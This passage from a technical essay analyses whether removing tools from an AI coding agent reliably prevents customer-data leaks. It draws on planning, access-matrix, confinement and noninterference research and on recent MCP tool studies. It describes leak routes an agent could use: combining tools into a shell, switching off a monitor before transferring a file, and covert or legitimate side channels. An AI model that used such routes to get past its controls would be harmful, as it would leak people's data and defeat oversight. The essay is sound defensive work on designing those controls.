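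If such a division exists, adding starting facts to the leak's group and removing starting facts from the other group can only add to what the agent can reach in the leak's group. The rules must also contain no loop in which a fact depends on its own absence. For example, the rules "a if not b" and "b if not a" pass Kunen's test, but they allow two different results, so there is no single closure to compare.

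The company's fallback fails the test. The write and test tools together give the agent a shell, the shell gives it read access, and read access contributes to the leak, so the test tool belongs in the leak's group. But the fallback grants email when the test tool is absent, and email also contributes to the leak, so the test tool also belongs in the other group and its sign is mixed.

There are several ways to deal with a component of mixed sign:

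- **Remove the dependence.** If the company deletes the fallback and grants email only by name, the test tool becomes an ordinary positive component.
- **Compare what the harness finally grants.** The configuration {read, write} turns into {read, write, email} when the harness starts. This is incomparable with {read, write, test}, so the company can't infer that it is safe.
- **Assume the worst.** The company can count all the component's positive effects as present and all its negative effects as absent. In this case it treats email as always available.
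- **Hold the component fixed.** If both configurations include the test tool, the fallback stays inactive in both and the rest of the comparison is valid.

With the fallback in place, 13 of the 32 configurations are safe. If the company assumes the worst and treats email as always available, it approves no unsafe configurations, but it also approves only six of the safe ones: the empty set, {write}, {test}, and the same three with email added. It unnecessarily rejects the other seven, including {read, write, test}, which it wanted to use.

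Long instruction files almost always contain both information that helps an agent act and rules that restrict it. A file might give the location of the deployment script, include a database password, forbid changes to the payment code and tell the agent what to do if a tool is missing. Deleting the file removes both the help and the restrictions, so we can't assume the agent will be more restricted without it.

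The company should first move anything that software enforces, such as a list of permitted commands, into separate components with their own signs. The remaining text can affect only the model's choices, and signs can't determine how, since a sentence forbidding an action could also alert the model to it. When comparing tool sets, it is simplest to keep the text identical in both configurations and test any edited version separately.

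### When nothing gained is lost

Security researchers also call a single run "monotonic" if capabilities persist throughout it, as the closure model assumes. A harness can have this property without being monotonic between configurations, and vice versa.

| Feature of the harness | Between configurations | Within a run |
|---|---|---|
| A single-use access code | Holds, because extra tools that the agent never calls don't use up the code | Fails, because the agent loses the code by using it |
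| A fallback that the harness chooses once, at the start | Fails, because removing one tool can add another | Holds, because the agent keeps whatever it was given |

Monotonicity within a run makes reachability much easier to compute. *Scalable, Graph-Based Network Vulnerability Analysis* (Ammann, Wijesekera and Kaushik, 2002) uses it to study how an intruder can combine weaknesses in a network. The paper describes the network as a list of facts, such as "the attacker has a shell on host 1". An exploit has preconditions, the facts it needs, and postconditions, the facts it makes true. For example, one exploit copies files to a victim's machine. It needs a copying program and a shell on the attacker's machine, a network connection, and a file on the victim's machine that marks the attacker's machine as trusted.

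Without further assumptions, an analyst has to track every combination of true and false facts. Ammann and colleagues cite an earlier exercise with only five hosts and eight exploits. The software took two hours and produced a graph with 5,948 nodes and 68,364 edges. Describing each state required 229 yes-or-no facts, which allow more than $10^{68}$ combinations.

Their own method needs at most 229 nodes for the same problem, one for each fact. It assumes that no exploit makes a satisfied precondition false, and that no precondition requires a fact to be false. These assumptions let the program work in rounds, as the closure algorithm does, without backtracking. With $A$ facts and $E$ exploits, the running time therefore grows at most in proportion to $A^2E$, which is polynomial rather than exponential.

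Some real exploits violate the assumption. One forwards traffic through an intermediate machine and occupies a free port there, so the attacker can't use that port for a second victim at the same time. Ammann and colleagues still model the port as free, because an attacker can switch back and forth between the two victims. Another exploit crashes the remote-login service it attacks, but it also gives the attacker full control of the machine, which is usually enough to restart the service. After more than a year of encoding exploits from training sessions for penetration testers, their laboratory had found none that fit the assumption less well than exploits like these. They acknowledge that such exploits could still exist.

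Podder, Caglar and colleagues (2025) say in *SPEAR* that most later work made the same assumption. They object that it can't represent an attacker who has to return to a machine visited earlier. This limitation matters to a defender who wants to know the attacker's actual route, but it doesn't make a verdict of "unreachable" wrong, because the monotone model lets the attacker keep every foothold at once. They also prove that once exploits can make facts false, deciding whether any attack path exists is PSPACE-complete. That makes it as hard as any problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, and no known algorithm solves all such problems in polynomial time.

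### Ignoring deletions to get an upper bound

Automated planning offers a general form of this shortcut. A planner looks for a sequence of actions that leads from a starting state to a goal. Each action $a$ has preconditions, a list of facts that it adds and a list that it deletes. In state $s$, the action leads to

$$s' = (s \setminus \mathrm{del}(a)) \cup \mathrm{add}(a)$$

The shortcut, known as ignoring delete lists or delete relaxation, drops the deletions, so the new state is $s \cup \mathrm{add}(a)$. *SAP Speaks PDDL* (2014), which applies planning to business processes, says that under this relaxation variables "accumulate, rather than change, their values". *The Metric-FF Planning System* (2011) traces the idea to planners of the 1990s, which used the length of a relaxed plan to estimate how far a state was from the goal.

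For safety, the set of facts that the relaxed problem can reach is more useful than the length of the plan. If every precondition requires only that facts be present, any sequence of actions that can be carried out in the real problem can also be carried out in the relaxed one. Both start in the same state, and each action adds the same facts in both. Because the relaxed problem never deletes facts, its state always contains the real state and so satisfies the next action's preconditions. The relaxed problem can therefore reach every fact that the real one can. If it can't reach the leak, neither can the real problem.

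An upper bound is sound if it never omits a reachable fact, and loose if it includes unreachable facts. Suppose a manager gives the coding agent one single-use approval, which it can use either to read the customer file or to open an outgoing connection. The agent can't do both, so the data can't leak. In the relaxed problem, the agent keeps the approval after using it, so it can do both and leak the data. The bound is sound but loose, and a company relying on it would reject a safe configuration.

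Negative preconditions can make the bound unsound. Suppose the agent can switch off a monitor, and a file-transfer service works only when the monitor isn't running. In the real system, the agent can leak the customer file in two calls, by switching off the monitor and then sending the file. In the relaxed problem, switching off the monitor doesn't delete the fact that it is running, so the transfer never becomes possible. The analysis would therefore wrongly rule out the leak.

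Drexler, Joergensen and Seipp (2026) avoid this error in *Parallel Lifted Planning via Semi-Naive Datalog Evaluation* by keeping only negative preconditions about facts that never change during a run. "The test tool is not installed" qualifies if nobody can install tools while the agent works. An analyst could therefore use it in a relaxed analysis of one configuration and get a sound bound. The bound wouldn't carry over to other configurations, because the tool may be installed there.

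For facts that do change, *SAP Speaks PDDL* refers to a known way of turning general preconditions into positive ones. In the monitor example, the analyst adds a new fact, "the monitor is off", which becomes true when the agent switches the monitor off, and makes the transfer require that fact. The relaxed state can then contain both "the monitor is on" and "the monitor is off". This contradiction is harmless, because the bound now includes the leak. Deleting the negative precondition is also sound, though it usually gives a looser bound.

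*Where 'Ignoring Delete Lists' Works* (2011) cites a proof by Bylander that, even without deletions, it is NP-hard to decide whether a plan exists with at most a given number of actions. A company can thus quickly find out whether the relaxed agent can reach the leak, but no fast method is known for finding the fewest calls it needs.

### What fifty years of access-matrix research adds

All these fast methods assume a fixed list of facts. *Protection in Operating Systems* (Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, 1976) showed what can happen when the list can grow. Its model is a table called an access matrix, with a row for each subject, such as a running program, and a column for each object, such as a file. Each cell lists the subject's rights over the object. Commands change the table by entering or deleting rights and by creating or destroying subjects and objects. A command can require certain rights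 to be present but can't require any to be absent.

They asked whether any sequence of commands could "leak" a given right, meaning enter it into a cell of the access matrix that did not contain it just before. They proved that no algorithm can answer this for every system. Their proof uses the matrix to simulate a general-purpose computer. Each subject represents one cell of the computer's memory, and commands create new subjects when the computer needs more. The right leaks exactly when the computer reaches a particular final state, so deciding safety would again mean solving the halting problem.

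*The Typed Access Matrix Model* (Sandhu, 1992) reports that safety remains undecidable in monotonic systems, which forbid deletion, if commands can test two cells at once. Intuitively, such a system can still record each step of a computation in new rows. Purdue University's lecture slides, *The Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Model*, also list the main results, which are as follows.

| Access-matrix system | Can an algorithm decide safety? |
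|---|---|
| No restrictions | No |
| No deletion, and conditions that test two cells | No |
| No deletion, and conditions that test one cell | Yes |
| One operation per command | Yes, but the problem is NP-complete |
| No creation of subjects or objects | Yes, but the problem is PSPACE-complete |

These limits on computing what a system can reach don't affect the comparison between configurations. If two starting tables have the same rows and columns but one contains extra rights, every command that runs from the table without those rights also runs from the table with them, because no command requires a right to be absent. The replay proof works even when nobody can compute either set of outcomes. However, if agents can create tools or start other agents, the company may be unable to establish that its largest configuration is safe.

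Sandhu's remedy is to give each subject and object a fixed type at creation. In his earlier model, safety becomes decidable if the types can't create one another in a cycle, and the typed matrix without deletion has similar properties. Sandhu also explains that a worst-case analysis can ignore a deletion if someone can undo it by granting the same right again. He calls this reversible kind by far the most common form of revocation.

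Harrison and colleagues also made a mistake about absence in their proof for systems in which each command performs a single operation. Several textbooks reproduced the mistake before Tripunitara and Li found it decades later in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*. Harrison and colleagues argued that the shortest sequence of commands ending in a leak contains no deletions, because any command that deletes a right can be skipped. They reasoned that leaving the right in place makes no difference to later commands, so those commands all still run and the last one still leaks.

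The conclusion about the final command doesn't follow, because although commands can't require a right to be absent, the definition of a leak does. In Tripunitara and Li's example, a single subject starts with the right $r$ over itself. The system has two commands, one that deletes $r$ and one that enters it. Deleting $r$ and then entering it counts as a leak. Without the deletion, $r$ is already in the cell, so entering it leaks nothing. The original algorithm tries only sequences of "enter" commands, with at most one creation at the start, so it would wrongly report this system as safe.

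The theorem itself survives. Tripunitara and Li show that the shortest sequence may have to delete $r$ from the cell where the leak will happen, or destroy and recreate the subject or object that the cell belongs to. It needs no other deletions or destructions. They work through five cases, according to the first creation command in the sequence, and limit the length in each. With $g$ rights, $s$ subjects and $o$ objects, the original limit was

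$$g(s+1)(o+1)+1$$

and the largest of the corrected limits is

$$g(s+1)(o+2)+4+g(2s+o+2)$$

The corrected limit is still polynomial, so a computer can check a proposed leak quickly and the problem is in NP, as Harrison and colleagues claimed.

Tripunitara and Li also propose a different definition, which they think was probably the intended one. Under this definition, a system is unsafe if a right can appear in a cell that did not contain it in the starting state. The original proof is then correct, because regaining a right that the subject held at the start no longer makes a system unsafe.

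Neither definition is suitable for comparing configurations. Suppose the only command adds $r$ to the table. If the subject starts with $r$, the system is safe under both definitions because nothing new can appear, but removing $r$ from the starting table makes it unsafe under both. For an agent, the forbidden outcome should therefore be "the agent has the email tool" rather than "the agent gains the email tool", since an agent that starts with email can never gain it.

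## Checking that the tool list is complete

A closure treats everything that doesn't follow from the listed tools and rules as impossible. Database researchers call this the closed-world assumption. For example, a program that finds no flight from Oslo to Lima in its timetable reports that no such flight exists. The assumption is reasonable for an airline's own timetable but riskier for an agent's tools, because they often come from other people, who can change them without telling anyone.

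An incomplete list usually leaves the ordering of configurations intact, because an unnoticed effect is available in both the larger and the smaller configuration. The ordering fails only if the omission differs between the two, for example if the smaller one contains an unlisted tool that the larger one lacks. Even when the ordering holds, the verdict that the largest configuration is safe may be wrong, and so may every verdict inferred from it.

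### How tool lists fall short

We can't infer much about what an agent can do from the number of tools it has. Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues compared the source code of eleven coding harnesses in *Harness Engineering* (2026). Claude Code had 43 tools, while Mini-SWE-Agent had only the bash shell. Mini-SWE-Agent's developers nevertheless report benchmark results in the same range as those of far larger systems.

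Many named tools only repackage what a shell can already do. In *The Devil Is in the Interface*, Xu, Saghir and colleagues (2026) built a set of search, viewing and editing tools entirely out of shell operations. They also gave some agents only Python and inspected 100 of their actions by hand. Agents with only a shell could also do 97 of them. A tool list that describes the shell as "runs commands" therefore leaves out most of what the shell lets an agent do.

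The list can also grow during a session. Some harnesses show the model a few tools at first, plus a search tool that loads others on request. A list made at the start then misses the tools that the search could load. Many harnesses also connect to tool servers, separate programs that offer tools through the Model Context Protocol, a standard created by Anthropic. The protocol's draft specification allows a server's set of tools to change over time and to depend on the credentials in the request. The 2025 specification recommends that servers announce changes, but only if they have declared support for such announcements.

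A field that looks like a limit on an agent's tools may not be one. Agents can load "skills", which are packages of instructions and code for particular tasks, and a skill can have a field called "allowed-tools". According to the references in *Beyond Maliciousness* (2026), a study of what skills expose to attack, this field in Claude Code lets the listed tools run without asking the user but doesn't block the others.

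Agents sometimes write new tools or start other agents. Barbaste and colleagues found skills that agents had written themselves. A tool that an agent writes adds nothing to the closure if it runs on the same machine with the same permissions, because the agent could already have run the same code. It does add something if it runs on another machine or under an account with more access. Similarly, a sub-agent with its parent's tools adds no new effects, but one that connects to extra tool servers may.

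### When a tool changes under the same name

A tool server's owner can change what a tool does without changing its name. *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning* (Kim and Kang, 2026) reports a case in the tool server for GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. A call that creates a repository and specifies only its name makes a public repository in version 1.3 and a private one in version 1.4. Suppose an agent prepares this call under version 1.4, and the company returns to version 1.3 while the call awaits approval. The manager then approves the call expecting a private repository, but the server creates a public one.

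Comparing tool descriptions would reveal the change in that case, but it doesn't always work. Kim and Kang also tested two versions of a server for Git, the program that tracks changes to code. The relevant tool description was the same in both. In all three paired runs, the older version created a file in response to a call that the newer version rejected.

An unchanged version number doesn't guarantee unchanged behaviour either. *ProbeID* (2026) repeated identical test calls to tools on 16 servers over several weeks. Seven tools changed their behaviour, although every server still reported its original version. A different answer doesn't necessarily mean that the tool has a new effect, since a search tool may just have newer results.

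Public registries, where developers find tool servers, don't fill this gap. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026) compared successive versions of 8,900 registered servers and found that the registry keeps no versions of tool definitions, so developers can't use it to see when a tool's behaviour has changed. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026) found that change is common, with the latest versions of the servers it studied having modified 32.5% of their original tools and deprecated another 22.1%.

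An approval is therefore valid only for the version that someone examined. Installing a fixed version works for software on the company's own machine, but it can also block harmless calls after an update. Kim and Kang's system instead records which version the agent was shown when it prepared a call. Another version can carry out the call only if the company authorised that version in advance and an analysis of its code shows that its effects stay within what the call permits. In a test with six pending calls, strict version pinning blocked all six, while their system completed the three that would still create something private and blocked the three that would now create something public.

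### Replacing tool names with effects

A company can check a tool list by asking what the tools do together and comparing the answer with what it meant to allow. The check has four steps:

1. Replace each tool name with the effects its calls can have, including where they can send data.
2. Write down the rules by which effects combine to make others possible.
3. Compute the closure.
4. Reject the list if the closure contains an effect that the company hasn't declared.

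In symbols, let $e(t)$ be the effects of tool $t$ and $D$ the effects that the company has declared acceptable. A configuration with tool set $A$ passes if

$$\mathrm{cl}\Big(\bigcup_{t \in A} e(t)\Big) \subseteq D$$

The first step should cover every tool the agent could load, including those it can't see at the start. If a tool's effects are unknown, it is safest to assume the worst. The Model Context Protocol (2026) does this by default, treating a tool with no labels as one that may change things, destroy data and interact with the outside world. A server can label a tool as less risky, but the project warns that a server can give false labels and that harnesses shouldn't trust labels from untrusted servers.

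Step 4 can reveal unexpected consequences of the written rules, but it can't detect a missing rule. It is useful in practice mainly because someone has to examine effects that a list of names wouldn't show.

### One overlooked rule in the five-tool example

Suppose the coding company runs this check on its preferred configuration of read, write and test. It has declared three effects: reading files, changing files and running the test suite. The closure also contains "run any command", because write and test together yield a shell. The company hasn't declared that effect, so the list fails the check.

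After this failure, an engineer should ask what commands can do on that machine. Suppose the engineer finds that the machine downloads software packages from an outside server, and that a command can upload files to the same server. The block on outgoing connections is then incomplete, and the fourth rule applies: the shell can send data out. The table shows why the number of safe configurations falls from 19 to 9.

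| Configurations | Number | Safe under the original rules | Safe with the fourth rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither email nor shell | 8 | 8 | 6 |
| Shell but not email | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Email but not shell | 8 | 3 | 3 |
| Both email and shell | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 32 | 19 | 9 |

All ten configurations that become unsafe lack the email tool. Eight contain the shell, and the other two, {write, test} and {read, write, test}, can produce a shell. Dropping email is therefore no longer enough, and the company must also drop the shell and either the write or the test tool.

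The nine safe configurations are the empty set, the four single tools other than the shell, and four pairs: {read, write}, {read, test}, {write, email} and {test, email}. None of them lets a coding agent both change the code and test its changes, so a company that relied only on removing tools would lose much of the agent's usefulness.

It might instead run the tests on a separate machine that holds no customer records. This wouldn't fix {read, write, test} if that machine can upload files, because the agent could read the records with the file reader, copy them into a test file and run the test to upload them. Closing the outgoing connection would remove the fourth rule and make all ten configurations safe again.

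### An inventory of one agent's tools

The rule in this example is realistic. For *Reachability, Not Observation*, Takashita asked a commercial coding agent to list every tool its harness offered in one session. The agent found 143 tools and sorted them into ten types of effect. Only 43 of the tools were visible at the start, and the other 100 appeared only after the agent used a search tool.

The 43 visible tools already covered all ten types of effect, so the other 100 added no new type, although they might still have added new destinations or finer control. For each type, Takashita then removed every tool with that effect except the shell and checked whether the effect was still reachable.

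| Effect | Tools visible at the start | Tools loaded later | Still reachable through the shell? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write a file | 3 | 3 | Yes |
| Start a process | 1 | 3 | Yes |
| Reach the network | 1 | 6 | Yes |
| Change the code repository | 1 | 7 | Yes |
| Read secrets stored in the environment | 1 | 0 | Yes |
| Change an external service | 12 | 28 | No |
| Publish something | 1 | 9 | No |
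| Reach a person | 7 | 4 | No |
| Start another agent | 6 | 0 | No |
| Act at a later time | 4 | 1 | No |

Five of the ten types survived. The other five were blocked because they need credentials that the shell didn't have, not because the tool list was shorter. This protection could be fragile, because the shell could still read secrets stored in its environment. If one of those secrets were a password for a publishing service, the agent could use it to publish through the shell. A full closure would need a rule for each such combination.

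Removing only the shell also achieved little. The agent could no longer read secrets, but it still had at least one tool for every other type of effect. To remove an effect, a company has to remove both the tools named for it and any general tool that can reproduce it.

The inventory covers one session in one environment, so we can't infer from it how common these proportions are. The agent classified the tools itself, from their descriptions, and nobody audited their code. If a description omitted an effect, the inventory would omit it too. The inventory also shows only which types of effect the tools offered. The harness could ask for permission before individual calls and might have refused some of them.

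### Testing the check with planted faults

Takashita also tested a check of this kind on a trading application. The application contains an AI component that must never place an order, change a practice account's ledger or alter the user's settings. An older test searched one source file for forbidden names such as "place_order", but that name appeared nowhere in the program. The list of forbidden names didn't include either of the functions that placed and sold orders.

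The new check starts from a map of what each part of the program may do. It traces which functions call which others, starting from every point where outside input enters, and fails if a part can reach something that the map doesn't allow. It also requires the map to be complete. If the map lists two files that a function writes to and the code contains a call that writes to a third, the check won't run until someone adds the third file.

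To compare the two methods, Takashita planted eight faults in a copy of the application. One fault called the order function through a helper, for example, and another wrote directly to the ledger without using the "buy" function. The new check caught all eight. The search for forbidden names caught two, both of which put a forbidden name in the file it searched.

Takashita wrote both the check and the faults, so a score of eight out of eight is little evidence that the check catches faults Takashita didn't think of. In a second application, which was a harder test, the check first reported that 3 of the 38 exposed functions could reach a dangerous operation, when 11 could. It detected only one of the two ways that parts of that program send messages to each other, and it missed some calls because their module names had a prefix. Takashita corrected both problems in an afternoon. Until then,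 the check had relied on a closed-world assumption of its own, that every call looked like the calls in the first application.

### Why removing redundant tools often changes little

Some experiments suggest that removing tools hardly affects what coding agents achieve. *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?* (Yang, Yu and Desell, 2026) compared three sets of tools for Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex on 93 computing tasks and 100 software repairs. The first set was the agent's normal tools. The second had a shell and, on Claude Code, tools for reading and searching files, but no file-editing tools. The third had a single tool that runs Python and shell commands. Each agent attempted each task three times with each set.

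For each combination of agent and task type, pass rates differed by less than three percentage points across the three sets. The differences between the single-tool set and the cheaper of the other two were 0.0 points on computing tasks and −1.7 on repairs for Claude Code, and +2.5 and +0.3 respectively for Codex. None was statistically significant, though samples of this size can't rule out small effects.

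All three tool sets let the agent run code, which is enough to read, search and change files without separate tools, so their closures were nearly the same. The experiment therefore supports only the narrow conclusion that removing tools has little effect on success if a general tool remains and the model can use it well. It didn't test removing the general tool too. An agent that can only read files can't repair a bug in one, so its pass rate on the repairs would be zero.

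The Codex results also need caution because Codex had no setting that disabled its file-editing tool. The researchers instead instructed the model not to use it, which changed the context but left the model able to call the tool. In an audit of one set of repair runs, Yang and colleagues counted 344 edits with that tool under the normal configuration, seven under the shell configuration and four under the single-tool one. The instruction almost always worked, but the limit it placed on the tool's use was only measured in testing, not enforced by the software.

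*An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found larger differences with other models. The researchers compared a shell alone with a full set of eight tools: the shell, six tools for reading, writing and finding files, and one for fetching web pages. They tested both versions on 500 software repairs from SWE-Bench Verified and 89 command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.1. The table gives the percentage of tasks each model completed.

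| Model | Repairs, full set | Repairs, shell only | Command-line tasks, full set | Command-line tasks, shell only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3 30B | 25.2 | 10.2 | 13.5 | 3.4 |
| Nemotron-3 120B | 44.0 | 42.4 | 28.1 | 23.6 |
| Nemotron-3 550B | 65.8 | 69.4 | 44.9 | 50.6 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 68.6 | 45.4 | 37.1 | 43.8 |

Success fell in five of the eight comparisons and rose in three. On both benchmarks, the smallest model did much worse with only a shell. On the command-line tasks, 66% of its shell-only runs ended after it had tried to call tools it no longer had. The shell could have done most of the same work, but the model didn't use it that way. The largest model did better with only a shell on both benchmarks, but only its gain on the repairs was statistically significant.

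Fan and colleagues caution that they changed more than the number of tools. The file tools came with automatic checks, such as refusing to change a file that the agent hadn't read, and the instructions also differed, so the results compare two whole interfaces. A weak model's low score also doesn't show that a configuration is safe, because a stronger model that the company installs later may use the shell to do what the weak one failed to do.

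Xu and colleagues deliberately gave agents six interfaces with roughly the same capabilities as a shell, and recorded 11,700 attempts at software repairs by three models. As they expected, each model solved a similar share of problems with every interface. In all three studies, every configuration could run code, so none of them shows how much protection the coding company would gain by removing the shell and every other way of running commands.

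### Finding a tool's effects from its code

The first step of the check requires knowing each tool's effects. The easiest source is the description that the tool's developer writes for the model, but it can be wrong. In *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a language model to compare the descriptions of 17,030 tools with their code. They found 1,907 tools whose code didn't match the description, across 775 of the 2,214 servers in the study.

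The most common error, at 35.4% of cases, was a description that overstated what the code could do. This error is harmless for a safety check, though if the company believes the description, the closure becomes too large and the company may reject a safe configuration. Undeclared side effects, which made up 24.8% of cases, or about 470 tools, are dangerous because they can make the closure too small. One tool was described as converting PDF files on the user's own machine but uploaded them to an outside service. If the coding company listed that tool as "reads files", its closure would omit the leak.

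A better method is static analysis, in which a program examines the tool's code without running it and considers every path that an execution could take. *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents* (Adam, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses static analysis to produce a short list of each tool's effects, called a synopsis. In the paper's example, a tool is described as writing a file, but it also sends the length of the file's contents to a service that collects usage statistics. The analysis follows the code from the start of the tool to the library functions that write files and open network connections, so the synopsis lists both effects.

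Static analysis often can't determine details such as which file a tool will write to, because the agent supplies the file's location only when it makes the call. To stay sound, the analysis has to assume that the tool can write anywhere. Adam and colleagues tested their prototype on three scenarios, each with a harmless and a harmful version. Static analysis alone blocked all three harmful versions but also one harmless one. When they added small sandboxes, which check the actual location or destination just before each effect occurs, the system blocked only the harmful versions. The test was small, and the method requires developers to add the sandboxes to their tools.

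A list of effects can also be too short because an analysis of a tool's own code doesn't cover what happens inside a shell command, a database or a web service that the tool calls. The prototype works on tools written in Rust, a language whose strict rules make effects easier to trace. Adam and colleagues expect more difficulty with Python and JavaScript, in which many tool servers are written. An analyser can remain sound by treating anything it can't follow as capable of any effect, but it will then reject more safe tools.

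Some scanners don't take this precaution. *Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities* (Huang, Huang and Milani Fard, 2026) tests one of them on nine deliberately vulnerable tool servers. The scanner's static analysis flagged both servers written in Python but none of the seven written in JavaScript, which it couldn't analyse, and it gave those seven a risk score of zero. A company that read the zero as "no dangerous effects" would be making the closed-world assumption about code that the analysis hadn't examined.

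Huang and colleagues also ran each server in a sandbox while a monitor recorded its file access, network connections and commands. This method flagged all nine servers. But the test included no harmless servers, and five servers with different flaws received the same score, so it doesn't show how well the monitor separates safe tools from dangerous ones. Monitoring also records only what happens during the trial, so a trial run on a Tuesday would miss a tool that uploads files only on Mondays.

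Skills raise a different problem, because they contain instructions in ordinary language as well as code. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) limits its guarantees to a skill's code, settings and other fixed data, since a model may interpret the instructions in different ways. This makes behaviour harder to predict, but the closure already allows for every sequence of calls that the instructions might prompt. *Runtime Skill Audit* (2026) notes that static analysis can't reliably determine whether a rule in a skill will run or which files it will touch. For an upper bound, the company can assume that the rule runs and can touch any file the agent's permissions allow.

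Remote tools are the hardest to check, because the company may never see their code. Even if the owner publishes the code, the server may run different code. Adam and colleagues propose remote attestation, in which special hardware proves which program a server is running. Without such proof, the company can still limit what it gives the tool. A remote tool that has no credentials for the company's systems and never receives customer data can't leak that data, whatever its code does. So the company must also check that no other tool can pass customer data to the remote tool.

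## Checking for effects that bypass the tools

Even a complete and accurate tool list covers only what an agent does by calling tools. An agent also writes answers that people read, leaves files that other programs open, and keeps shared machines busy. An agent has a side channel if it can affect the world or receive information by any route other than its listed tools and the context that the harness supplies. The replay proof assumes that there are no side channels.

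This assumption justifies the step that treats the state of the world as unchanged between calls. Suppose the coding agent has only the file reader. It quotes a customer's address in an answer, and an engineer forwards the answer to an outside contractor. Customer data has left the company, although no tool call sent it. No sequence of calls ends in that state, so $\mathrm{Reach}(c)$ doesn't include it, and the company's verdict of "safe" is wrong.

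As with an unlisted tool, the comparison between two configurations can still hold unless the smaller one has a channel the larger one lacks. For example, a developer might remove the test tool and ask a colleague to run the agent's tests on a laptop with outgoing connections, which the test machine didn't have.

### The confinement problem

*A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) illustrates the problem with a customer who has to give data to a program, the service, whose owner must not receive the data. Unlike a wrong answer from the service, a leak usually leaves the customer no evidence.

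Lampson lists ways in which data could escape and sorts them into three kinds of channel.

| Kind of channel | Lampson's example | A similar case for the coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Storage, which the service can write and an unconfined program can read | A temporary file that the owner looks for | A notes file that another agent opens later |
| Legitimate, meaning an output the service is supposed to produce | The bill, which the owner receives | The agent's report to an engineer |
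| Covert, meaning something never intended to carry information | The service's effect on the speed of the computer | How long the agent's tests keep a shared machine busy |

Storage can be hard to recognise. Some systems don't let one program write to a file while another is reading it. On such a system, a service that can only read files can still send its owner a yes or a no by keeping a file open or closing it. The owner tries to write to the file and gets an error only if it is open. You couldn't tell that this was possible from a tool list that describes the service as "reads files".

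The simplest rule that guarantees confinement is total isolation, where the service keeps no memory between uses and calls no other program. Lampson rejects this rule as impractical, since even opening a file is a call to the operating system. A weaker rule lets the service call programs the customer trusts, and requires any other program it calls to be confined too. For the coding agent, the company therefore has to trust or confine every helper, and every helper's helpers.

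For legitimate and covert channels, Lampson proposes masking, in which the customer determines what goes into the channel. For example, the customer could calculate the bill from a published price list, so the service could only accept or refuse the job. To mask a covert channel, the operating system may have to slow the service down or create pointless disk activity so that the service's effect on the computer matches what the customer specified. This can use a lot of computing resources. According to lecture slides from Purdue University, Lipner concluded in 1975 that designers could close storage and legitimate channels with little loss of efficiency, but that closing covert ones seemed to reduce performance unreasonably.

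### Deleting one party's actions

Lampson's categories help find channels but don't give an exact test for whether one exists. *Security Policies and Security Models* (Goguen and Meseguer, 1982) provides such a test, called noninterference. One group of users does not interfere with another if deleting everything the first group does never changes what the second group sees.

They model a system as a machine that receives commands from users, changes its state and shows each user some output. Let $w$ be a sequence of commands, and let $[\![w]\!]_u$ be what user $u$ sees after it. Let $p_G(w)$ be the same sequence without the commands from group $G$. Then $G$ does not interfere with $u$ if

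$$[\![w]\!]_u = [\![p_G(w)]\!]_u \quad\text{for every sequence } w$$

Suppose the coding agent and an outside contractor store files on the same 100-megabyte disk. The contractor can't open or list the agent's files but can see how much space is free. The table compares this arrangement with one where each has a separate 50 megabytes.

| Commands | Answer with a shared disk | Answer with separate allowances |
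|---|---|---|
| The agent saves a 3 MB file, then the contractor asks for the free space | 97 MB | 50 MB |
| The contractor asks for the free space | 100 MB | 50 MB |

With the shared disk, deleting the agent's command changes the answer, so there is a channel. The agent can send a number by choosing the size of a file. With separate allowances, the two answers match, but this checks only one sequence, and the definition covers all sequences.

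Rushby (1992), in *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies*, shows how to cover every sequence by checking single steps, building on a later result of Goguen and Meseguer. We first define when two states look the same to the contractor. In this example, they do if the contractor's own files are the same in both. We then check three conditions:

1. If two states look the same to the contractor, the contractor gets the same answers in both.
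2. If two states look the same to the contractor, they still do after the same command in each.
3. A command from the agent leaves the contractor's view unchanged.

These conditions are enough because they keep the contractor's view the same in the full sequence and the shortened one. Both runs start in the same state. Each contractor command occurs in both runs and keeps the views equal, by condition 2. Each agent command occurs only in the full run and changes nothing the contractor can see, by condition 3. The views are therefore equal at the end, so the final answers are equal by condition 1. Separate allowances meet all three conditions because the contractor's free space depends only on the contractor's files. The shared disk can't meet all three, because condition 1 requires the contractor's view to include the amount of free space, and the agent changes that amount, which violates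 condition 3.

The result covers only the outputs included in the model. If the contractor's request takes longer when the agent is busy and the model leaves out timing, the proof still holds, but the contractor can still learn about the agent's activity from the delay. Goguen and Meseguer also leave out whatever users learn from one another outside the system. They do allow a system to include manual steps, so the company could model the engineer who forwards answers as part of the system.

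### When fewer possible outputs reveal more

If a deterministic system satisfies noninterference, it still does after commands are removed, provided the remaining commands work as before. Every command sequence that remains was already possible before the removal, and so already met the condition. This inference can fail in nondeterministic systems.

*Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) describes a program that may output 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit. The possible outputs are 0 and 1 whatever the secret is, so someone who sees a 1 can't tell whether it is the secret. If a developer removes the first two options, the program always outputs the secret. It can do less than before, but anyone who knows how it works learns the secret from a single output.

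This doesn't contradict the bound on $\mathrm{Reach}$, which concerns the states that a single run can end in. Clarkson and Schneider call a requirement on individual runs a trace property. Removing possible runs can never break a trace property, such as "the system may not write to the network after reading from a file". Secrecy of the kind in their example is a hyperproperty, a requirement on the whole set of runs, because whether one run reveals anything depends on which other runs were possible.

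A company that wants a verdict on one configuration to hold for smaller ones should therefore forbid a state, such as "a customer record is on an outside machine". If it instead requires that outsiders learn nothing about its customers, and the system makes unpredictable choices, it has to check each configuration separately.

### Permission and authority

The engineer in the first example gave the coding agent a power that isn't on any list of its tools. In *Robust Composition*, Miller (2006) distinguishes permission, which is what a program may do directly, from authority, which is what it can cause directly or through others. In Miller's example, Alice may write to a computer's password file and Bob may only send messages to Alice. If Alice writes whatever Bob asks, Bob has authority to change the file without having permission.

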